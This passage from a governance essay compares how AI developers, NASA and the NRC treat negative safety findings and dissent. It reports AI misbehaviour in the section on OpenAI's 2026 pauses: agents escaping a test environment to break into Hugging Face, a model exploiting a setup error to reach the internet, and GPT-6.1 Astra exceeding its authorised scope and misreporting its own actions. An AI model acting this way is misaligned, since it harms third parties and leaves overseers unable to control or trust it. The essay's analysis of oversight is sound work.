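The judgement of these two people matters a lot because the tests are often inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So an evaluator who can't rule out a danger can trigger more analysis and disclosure, but not necessarily a delay.

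### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier rules were stricter on paper. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the earlier rules, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A finding that the protections were inadequate would therefore have required the company to stop work.

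Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

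Two of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or models that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
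- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when a rival with weak protections is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so. For models below the "highly capable" level, it promises to maintain certain protections, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. For models that might sabotage the work of organisations using them, Anthropic's own plan is to describe the models' behaviour and the company's monitoring in Risk Reports. A finding about unauthorised logins would probably fall into this category, so the policy would require Anthropic to analyse it but not to withhold the model.

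The main change for evaluators is what executives must do to continue after an evaluator says no. Under the old policy, executives had to fix the protections or change the policy. Now they have to explain in writing why the benefits justify the risks. On the scale of force, an evaluator's "no" is closer to requiring a reply than to holding the release.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regards the rewrite as a breach of trust, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of those people may have been employees who took a job because of the old commitment. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but a commitment to pause matters most when competitors are moving ahead, so dropping it for that reason removes much of its value.

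The old commitment also let Anthropic change the requirements. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but a verifier's discovery that such an insider could steal the model would have been a negative finding before the change and not after it.

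The 2026 policy contains one safeguard against abuse of the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic calls this argument "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

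This is a stronger control than the one OpenAI adopted for the same problem, because Anthropic's directors and trustees have to approve the decision. The 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, and must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The weakness in Anthropic's policy is that it does not specify who decides when the phrase "major role" applies. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, they can avoid the extra approval by putting more weight on another argument.

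### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' published rules are shorter on names and procedure.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring proof of safety. If a model reaches a critical level of ability, developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to release. Google makes the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The framework names several internal councils that might do this, including one for AGI safety. It does not specify who sits on them, whether they vote or who can overrule them, so an evaluator who reports a finding cannot tell from the framework who would make the final decision.

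Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is clearer about who decides. The executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. The company commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, like the rest of the company, but it does not require anyone to report individual negative findings to the board.

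Under Meta's February 2025 rules, a model that reaches the "high" risk level stays unreleased until Meta has reduced the risk, and development stops at the "critical" level. A leadership team can ask for more tests, require safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not name the members of this team or describe how employees can challenge its decision.

xAI published numerical limits in August 2025. A model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test. Numbers like these are useful to an evaluator, because an executive can't easily reinterpret them after seeing the results. But a limit of one lie in two is very loose, and xAI's framework referred only to "risk owners" without describing who could approve a release that missed the limits.

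### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) called this the awkward part of the company's announcement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escaped agents.

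The harm happened before any release decision, so a hold on release would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded by moving some of its checks earlier. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks and kept some larger runs on hold until it had set stricter requirements for the training environment. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra to pass what it called a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees could use the model.

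In early August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the critical level for cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the models it was building.

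By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI treated a full safety case as an aspiration and was still working on the framework. Such a rule would give a verifier's finding of "not shown" weight during training, months before a launch date exists and when less money is at stake.

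OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because its monitoring had caught a research model using a mistake in the system's setup to reach parts of the internet. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident publicly, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about disclosure, a small addition to its mainly advisory role.

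### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. Ray adds that the model did not check back for further directions.

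Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. The public accounts leave open who made it, and at least four versions fit the known facts:

- The Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, and Altman agreed.
- Jain or another safety leader stopped the model before the question reached Altman.
- The Safety and Security Committee halted the release or made clear that it would.
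- Altman or a delegate cancelled it for several reasons, of which safety was one.

If a safety leader at OpenAI can stop a launch, evaluators there mainly need to convince that person. If Altman made the decision, whether the next finding stops a launch depends on convincing him again, perhaps when a competitor is further ahead.

The standard that the model failed is also unclear. "Worse than its predecessor" compares it with the last model OpenAI accepted, and NASA came to accept O-ring erosion through the same kind of comparison. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was itself a poor baseline. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may well have an absolute limit too, but its public explanation relied on the comparison.

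OpenAI planned to improve the underlying model's behaviour and use it for later versions of GPT-6. The nuclear industry would call this rework rather than rejection. In November, OpenAI published safety ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and EconoTimes reported that the model was rated critical for cybersecurity. A critical rating had contributed to a slowdown in August, but such a rating evidently does not hold a model back permanently. The success of the rework depends on whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the two evaluations its predecessor failed, by the criteria OpenAI used in September.

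### What one refusal shows about a company's structure

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its DevDay event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, and responds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The finding evidently reached someone with authority who was willing to lose money over it.

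A company's decision to stop a release is weak evidence that its rules protect its verifiers well. Suppose a company with strong protection would stop a model that had badly failed verification 90 per cent of the time, and a company with weak protection would do so 60 per cent of the time. If we initially think the two kinds of company are equally likely, one stopped release raises the probability of strong protection only from 50 to 60 per cent.

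We would learn more from a company's response to an ambiguous finding. If the strong company would stop a doubtful model 60 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, a single refusal to release raises the probability that the company is the strong one from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the point holds for any figures with this pattern.

The refusals that become public are also a selected sample. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and outsiders don't know how many other negative findings executives overruled that year. A published count of holds and overrides, even without names or technical details, would show more about the structure than one well-known refusal.

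Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making such decisions, since each has a financial incentive to release the best model and its rivals may take advantage of any delay. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A company's incentive to launch would then no longer affect the final decision, but verifiers inside the company would still need protection, because a regulator would still rely heavily on what they found and on whether their managers passed it on. OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company, but they do not decide on releases.

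### The rules side by side

| Developer and date of rules | Force of a negative finding | Who can override it | What the board receives | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Hold if remaining risk is above acceptable levels; the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is advice | Chief executive or delegate; the board's safety committee can still halt the release | Briefings from company leaders on major releases | Both frameworks and a system card for each major model |
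| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mostly a required reply; delay in two defined situations for "highly capable" models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback, usually afterwards | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months, and system cards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Hold until a governance body accepts the safety case | Not specified | Not specified | The framework and model cards |
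| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause if the company can't sufficiently mitigate the risk | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight; no notice of individual findings specified | The framework |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" | A leadership team with unnamed members | Not specified | The framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical limits for release | Not specified | Not specified | The framework and its limits |

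## How staff can contest a finding that was overruled

A hold protects a finding only after somebody has recorded it as a failure. When the evaluator in the invented example reports that a model logged in to accounts without authorisation, the team lead could file this as an "observation" about an unrealistic test, and no hold would begin. If the team lead does record a failure, the chief executive could still override it after reading a summary that leaves out how often the model logged in this way. In both cases the evaluator needs a dissent route, a formal way to take a disagreement to someone higher up.

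### NASA's formal dissent

Under NASA's rules for managing space projects (NPR 7120.5), team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that someone judges not to be in NASA's best interests. The disagreement must also be important enough to need timely review by higher management. Smaller disagreements go to the project's own boards.

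The procedure has five steps:

1. The dissenter writes down the disagreement and asks for it to go through the formal process.
2. The two sides prepare a joint statement. It defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. They present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present it orally, with all the affected organisations in the room.
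4. The manager at that level decides. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to NASA's Administrator.
5. The manager writes down the decision, gives it to the dissenter and to the managers who were notified, and adds it to the project's records.

The technical authorities, who do not answer to the project manager, help the dissent through these steps.

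Writing a joint statement sometimes settles the argument. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* points out that if it does not, the next manager at least gets a clear account and can decide efficiently. However, the dissenter has to negotiate the list of facts with someone who is often more senior and has already won the argument once. Each side also states its position separately, which limits this disadvantage.

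Notifying the second level up is a simple and valuable protection. If this rule had existed before the Challenger disaster and a NASA engineer had filed a dissent with Stanley Reinartz, Arnold Aldrich would have heard the concerns about the O-rings even if Reinartz considered the matter closed.

NASA's formal dissent route ends with the Administrator, so it is of little use against decisions made above the agency. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, a formal dissent against cuts and other changes they blamed on the White House. The aviation magazine Flying reported that the administration dismissed their objections.

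### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two routes

The NRC has one route for disputes over a draft and another for positions it has already adopted. Both protect the regulator's own staff, such as its inspectors, but an engineer who works for a power plant can't use them.

The first route is called non-concurrence. Before the NRC issues a document, the employees who worked on it sign to show that they agree. Under Management Directive 10.158, an employee who disagrees can refuse to sign and give reasons in writing, and the managers responsible for the document have to respond before it goes out. The NRC expects informal conversations to settle most disagreements before this point. An NRC chart shows no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, when the agency had some 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

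The second route is the differing professional opinion, which Management Directive 10.159 governs. The NRC (2023) set these time goals in the current version:

| Step | What happens | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the opinion qualifies | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The submitter and the decision-maker try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Panel | The agency appoints a panel of experts | 10 |
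| Report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager answers in writing | 30 |
| Appeal | A higher official reviews the decision | 77 |

The first five steps add up to 135 business days, or about six months. An appeal adds nearly four more months. The NRC can extend both periods, and can move faster if the danger is urgent.

The panel normally has three members, one of them chosen from a list of names that the submitter may provide in order of preference. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the position under dispute. Under the directive, the panel should also disregard the submitter's qualifications and possible motives.

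Early in the review, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it. This helps keep the panel from answering an easier question than the one the submitter asked. It also fixes the scope, so a submitter who finds something new halfway through may have to start again.

The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and can reject everything the panel recommended. This is a weakness because that person may have originally approved the position. The submitter has 15 business days to appeal, in most cases to the Executive Director for Operations, the NRC's most senior staff official. Contractors can submit an opinion but can't appeal.

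The NRC gives employees working time to write their opinions. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to submit the opinion, though the NRC can't promise to keep the name secret. Whatever the outcome, the employee must carry out any work that follows from the decision.

While a case is open, the NRC shares the file only with people who need it. When the case closes, the submitter can ask for the file to be made public, and managers decide whether to release it and what to black out. In October 2008, one employee filed an opinion about the NRC's plan to close a long-running safety issue involving debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC named a panel four weeks later, but the appeal was still in progress in July 2009 (NRC, 2010). The public got the papers in 2010 through a freedom of information request.

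Panels sometimes agree with the dissenter. One panel reviewed the NRC's response to an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State. The dissenter argued, among other things, that the NRC was wrong to accept the plant's own review of how far the problem extended. The panel upheld this point, writing in the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) that it "could not understand the rationale" for the NRC's position.

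Staff have not always trusted these routes. In 2018 the NRC completed a study of reprisals against employees who raised concerns, and in 2019 it drew up changes to address the most common complaints about both procedures. The 2023 directive took account of that work, but two years later people were still asking for improvements. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, held a workshop in June 2025 for former commissioners, managers and staff, with one session on improving how the NRC handles differing opinions and concurrence. Both routes existed then, but the regulator's 2026 overhaul may have changed them.

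### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck used both routes. He spent several years as the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2008 researchers identified a new earthquake fault, the Shoreline fault, less than a mile offshore. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later calculated how strongly this fault and two others nearby could shake the reactors.

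Peck noticed that the results were higher than the limit for one of the earthquakes in the plant's licence. He argued that nobody had shown, by the methods the licence required, that the plant's safety equipment would survive, so the reactors should shut down until the NRC approved a change to the licence. He did not claim to have shown that the plant would fail in an earthquake. The NRC replied that the shaking would be no worse than engineers had already allowed for in their study of a larger fault, the Hosgri. Peck answered that the Hosgri study used less demanding assumptions and could not replace the missing analysis.

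In 2012 Peck filed a non-concurrence on an NRC inspection report that accepted the owner's position. The outcome did not change, so in July 2013 he submitted a differing professional opinion. A panel reviewed it and disagreed with him, and in May 2014 the director of the NRC's reactor office rejected it. Peck appealed. The Associated Press published the story that August, while the appeal was pending, and in September the Executive Director for Operations denied the appeal. The NRC then released the case file.

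The procedure gave Peck most of what it promises. Experts from outside his chain of command examined his argument, two senior officials answered him in writing, and anyone can now read both sides. But the final answer came about 14 months after his opinion. The two reactors kept running the whole time, and nothing in the procedure would have stopped them. If Peck was right, they spent more than a year in a condition that their licence did not allow.

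### The Starliner test flight

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could dock only after four of them had recovered. NASA spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in it. Starliner returned empty in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

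During the summer there were rumours of heated arguments and formal dissents. The Space Review reported that NASA officials said there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet on what to do. The officials later described the decision to bring the capsule back empty as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said there was "some tension" in the debate but that it was not heated.

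NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, gives a much worse picture. Its section on the organisation draws on interviews with 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes one who called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in" and another who recalled yelling in meetings. Strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's programme seemed too optimistic about the data, and some interviewees thought they were lobbying. The report concluded that this discouraged dissent, which one interviewee compared to "pushing a rock uphill".

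Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe, as the Thiokol engineers had felt before Challenger. Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to every one in case the decision was made there. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, people also reported that questions were labelled "too detailed" or "out of scope", with no mechanism to ensure anyone dealt with them.

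According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the report also found that overlapping roles made it unclear who had authority to decide. NASA's safety advisory panel had made a similar criticism in December 2025. Panel member and former astronaut Charlie Precourt said that Boeing and the programme had signalled that they expected the crew to return in Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that the panel thought formally declaring a mishap or close call would have helped.

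NASA did not ignore the doubters, who got the result they wanted. The interviews also record how people felt some time later, when they knew that another thruster had failed on the way home. But the case exposes a gap in the formal procedure. Staff can formally dissent only from a decision, and for most of the summer NASA had not made one, though many staff believed that the programme's leaders had already made up their minds. The NRC's non-concurrence process avoids this problem because employees can use it while a document is still a draft.

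NASA has since become more cautious about the capsule. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* reported in September 2026 that no astronauts would fly in the capsule before 2028.

### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 an uncrewed test flight called Artemis I sent NASA's Orion capsule around the Moon. The heat shield protected the capsule on its return but unexpectedly lost large chunks of its charred outer layer. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield's material, Avcoat, which was not porous enough to let it escape. NASA decided to fly the next mission, Artemis II, with four astronauts and a nearly identical shield, but on a different path through the atmosphere.

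The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argues that NASA's computer model could not predict how cracks grow or when pieces break off, and that changing the path would therefore do little to prevent another loss. He also alleges that NASA repeatedly shut out disagreement:

- After a test flight in December 2014, engineers filed a dissenting opinion against replacing the shield's honeycomb structure with solid blocks. Programme leaders dismissed it.
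- The head of the independent review team told its members early on that their report would contain no dissenting opinions.
- In January 2026 the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda to a meeting about the shield but opened it by saying that the decision to fly was final. Camarda had one day to read the technical documents and could not present his own case.

Camarda did not serve on the review team, so the second allegation is second-hand. Other accounts support part of the third. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, which quotes a reporter who attended, says Isaacman made clear at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. He hoped that access to NASA's experts would ease his guests' concerns. He had also invited two reporters for openness.

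The meeting did reassure another sceptic, Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on the review team. He told CNN that this was "a deviant heat shield" and not one that NASA would want to give its astronauts. But according to TechSpot, his doubts eased when he saw how closely the model matched the Artemis I flight and laboratory tests, and he thought it was accurate enough to support the new path. So two outside experts studied much the same evidence and disagreed, and NASA was not obviously unreasonable in siding with one of them.

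Artemis II flew from 1 to 10 April 2026. Ten days after it landed, NASA said that the shield had "performed as expected", and Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reported that it had lost very little char. A safe landing alone would have been weak evidence, as the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger were. The small char loss is better evidence because it bears on the two sides' predictions, and it counts against Camarda's claim that the new path would make little difference.

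Whether NASA handled the disagreement well is still an open question. A meeting held after the Administrator has accepted a decision can explain that decision, but attendees should not expect to change it. To test Camarda's argument, NASA needed to give him the documents weeks earlier and have someone other than the programme's own engineers respond to it. If the review team's leader did rule out dissenting opinions, the public could not know whether the team's agreement was genuine.

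### What AI developers publish

None of the six AI companies' release rules described in the previous section appears to include a route like these. An evaluator cannot learn from them whom to approach after a manager rejects a finding, how long an answer should take, or whether the objection will reach the person who decides on the release. The companies may have internal procedures that outsiders cannot see.

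The reporting policies that AI companies publish are mostly meant for misconduct. OpenAI has a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously. These channels are useful when someone has broken a rule, but they do not suit an evaluator whose manager sincerely believes that a test was unrealistic, because the evaluator would have to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing to get a technical question reviewed.

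Two companies have arrangements that go part of the way towards letting staff contest an overruled finding. Anthropic's board receives the internal feedback on each Risk Report, but staff who object have no right to a reply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group offers a route for dissent, but only on whether to disclose a safety incident. The EU Code of Practice describes letting staff challenge decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but leaves companies to decide how to do this.

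### What a usable route needs

The NASA and NRC procedures, and the cases in which they worked badly, suggest four requirements:

- A deadline short enough to matter. The NRC's 135 business days would be useless to an AI evaluator, because the company might have released the model and replaced it by then. Five business days is more realistic for a dispute about a launch, and the release should wait for the answer.
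- A decider who did not make the first decision and does not report to the person who did. The NRC meets this requirement only on appeal.
- The dissenter's own words, unedited, all the way up. Managers can add their reply but should not summarise the objection in place of the original. The NRC risk analyst who complained after Davis-Besse that others had misdescribed his dissent would have had less to complain about.
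- A written answer that deals with the argument, and a copy in the release file.

The route should also open as soon as someone downgrades a finding, even if nobody has decided on the release yet. Otherwise staff at an AI company can spend weeks arguing against a decision that has not officially been made, as happened with Starliner.

Suppose an evaluator finds four unauthorised logins in 3,000 tasks and the team lead records them as a fault in the test. On Monday the evaluator writes one page explaining why the test was sound and attaches the transcripts. The team lead adds a reply on Tuesday. A senior evaluator from another team, chosen from three people the first evaluator suggested, reruns the disputed tasks on Wednesday and Thursday. On Friday the chief risk officer, who had no part in the first decision, restores the finding or explains in writing why it should stay downgraded. If the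 chief executive can't wait until Friday, they can still issue an override, but the first evaluator's page goes to the board with it.

If a company stops a launch for every dissent, any evaluator can delay the launch by a week. Some employees might misuse this, or file the same objection before every release. The NRC refuses to reopen an issue it has already considered unless there is significant new information, and an AI company could adopt the same rule. It could also limit the automatic delay to findings about requirements it has named in advance. A week's delay for an occasional mistaken dissent seems acceptable, though it would seem less so to a company whose rival launches during that week.

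### Hearing without change

Critics can fairly say that these routes let people speak without changing the decision. Peck lost twice. Programme leaders dismissed the engineers' dissent about Orion's heat shield, by Camarda's account, and the Trump administration disregarded the letter from NASA's staff. The NRC's panels can't bind anyone. A company might even use a dissent procedure to tell a regulator or a court that it had listened to every objection.

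Dissenters can be wrong, so losing does not prove that a hearing was a sham. Camarda seems to have been wrong about the effect of the new path. If every dissent succeeded, any dissenter could veto a decision. The partly successful challenge over the Columbia Generating Station shows that an NRC panel can find its own agency's reasoning unsound, and a panel that can do this is worth having even when it usually agrees with management.

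Counting successful appeals also leaves out disputes that never become formal. A team lead who knows that the evaluator's own account may reach the chief risk officer has a reason to rerun the test before downgrading the result. The NRC tries to settle cases informally, and when it succeeds, there is no decision to count. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and anyone defending a useless procedure could also cite it.

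A company can make the objection easier to test by recording what happened after each dissent, such as whether it reversed the decision, released the model to fewer users, ran another test or added monitoring. The board can then count these results as it counts findings and overrides. Even if only one dissent in four deserved some change, and the company made every deserved change, the chance that 12 in a row would change nothing is about 3 per cent.

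The strongest answer to the critics is to give a dissent some practical effect while it is pending. Peck's opinion had none, so the NRC could take 14 months to answer it without consequences for itself or the plant. If a release has to wait for the answer, the executives who want to launch will also want a quick and competent review.

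## Pay, appointment, removal and exit terms

A company can answer every dissent on time and still penalise the dissenter later. Suppose the chief risk officer restores the evaluator's finding about unauthorised logins, and the launch slips by six weeks. The evaluator's year-end bonus is smaller because the launch missed its target. A promotion goes to a colleague whom the developers find easier to work with. The product group stops inviting the evaluator to its design meetings, where evaluators learn what to test. In the spring the company reorganises and moves the evaluator to a team that writes documentation.

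Each of these decisions has an ordinary explanation that may be true. The managers need not have coordinated, and some may have forgotten the finding. An investigator would probably find no motive, but the evaluator's colleagues will still form their own views about why the decisions were made.

Reorganisations are especially hard to judge from outside. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a year after announcing it. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. NBC Los Angeles (2024) carried a report that some members were moving to other teams. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had just resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These events do not show that OpenAI meant to punish anyone, and any company has to be able to move its staff.

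A board can at least look for a pattern in appraisals. Suppose ten verifiers have recorded serious negative findings over two years. If the findings did not affect their appraisals, each would have about an even chance of a rating above the company's median, and the chance that at most one of the ten would get such a rating would be about 1 per cent. The count should include people who have left, since they may have left because of their ratings.

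### Shares in the company

Equity often makes up most of a technology employee's pay, according to Business Insider. This gives verifiers at AI companies a conflict of interest even when no manager pressures them. A verifier who holds shares worth $2 million loses $100,000 if a delayed launch lowers the company's value by 5 per cent. The timing can make this worse at a private company, where employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. A negative finding a month before the sale may reduce what the verifier and their colleagues receive for their shares.

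Owning shares can also give a verifier a reason to report. If a hidden defect causes a disaster, the company may lose far more than 5 per cent of its value. That should matter to a verifier who expects to hold the shares for ten years, but not much to one who plans to sell within a year. If the disaster mostly harms people outside the company, the share price may hardly change.

US rules prevent this conflict among financial auditors by forbidding members of an audit team to own shares in the client. An AI company could pay its verifiers in cash, or sell their shares for them on a fixed timetable set without regard to launches. But if the company did well, verifiers paid in cash would watch their colleagues get rich, and the best verifiers might move to the product group. An award linked to the average value of several AI companies would reduce the problem, because it would rise with the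 industry but depend much less on any one launch.

### An illustration of what silence pays

The following figures are invented. A verifier has found a serious defect that nobody else knows about, and can report it or keep quiet. Reporting pays only if

*qP* > *rC* + *E*

where *q* is the chance that someone later traces the hidden defect to the verifier, *P* is the penalty if that happens, *r* is the chance of reprisal for reporting, *C* is what reprisal would cost, and *E* is the loss on the verifier's shares.

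If *q* is 0.1, *P* is $500,000, *r* is 0.2, *C* is $300,000 and *E* is $100,000, a verifier who reports avoids an expected penalty of $50,000 but takes on expected costs of $60,000 from reprisal and $100,000 on the shares. The verifier is therefore $110,000 better off, in expectation, by staying silent.

| Change | *qP* | *rC* + *E* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $160,000 | Silence, by $110,000 |
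| The verifier's pay no longer depends on the launch (*E* = 0) | $50,000 | $60,000 | Silence, by $10,000 |
| Reprisal becomes rarer (*r* = 0.05) | $50,000 | $115,000 | Silence, by $65,000 |
| Both of these changes | $50,000 | $15,000 | Reporting, by $35,000 |
| Repeat tests expose more hidden defects (*q* = 0.4) | $200,000 | $160,000 | Reporting, by $40,000 |

With these numbers, neither fixing the pay nor reducing reprisal is enough by itself. Board consent to removal, appraisal outside the product group and joint signatures all lower *r*. A career path away from the product line and legal remedies such as back pay lower *C*. Repeat tests by a second team raise *q*. A company could also raise *P* by punishing concealment more severely, but it would have to be sure it could tell concealment from an honest miss, or careful people would avoid the job.

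The model leaves out conscience and professional duty, which matter a great deal. Many people become safety evaluators because they want to find problems, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger though they had nothing to gain by it. Honesty would cost this verifier $110,000, and plenty of people would still be honest. But a company that relies on this will gradually lose those people, or end up with verifiers who can afford the loss.

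### Bias without dishonesty

The calculation assumes that the verifier knows about the defect and decides whether to hide it. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), argued that this is usually wrong for financial auditors, whose clients hire them, pay them and can replace them. They thought that few auditors knowingly trade their honesty for fees. They argued that the wish to keep a client gradually changes how an auditor reads ambiguous evidence, while the auditor still believes the judgement is impartial. They called this process "moral seduction".

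*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, described an experiment on this in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half imagined that another company doing business with it had hired them. Auditors in the first group were on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. No real client or fee was involved, so imagining the relationship was enough to affect their judgments.

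The experimenters chose cases that left room for interpretation, so we can infer little from the result about plain failures. But much of an AI evaluator's work also requires judgement, such as deciding whether a model "deceived" a tester or whether a simulated office was realistic enough to count. A verifier with shares in the company may sincerely come to favour the convenient answer. The threat of repeat measurements can deter auditors from inventing passing results, as some in the Gujarat experiment seem to have done, but it is much harder to deter people who do not think they are doing anything wrong.

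Goodwill and ethics training are therefore not enough. Bazerman and his colleagues proposed that companies hire an audit firm for a fixed period, with no power to dismiss it during that time, and then switch to another firm. An AI company could give its most doubtful transcripts to a scorer who owns no shares in the company and is not told which answer would delay the launch.

### What bank regulators require

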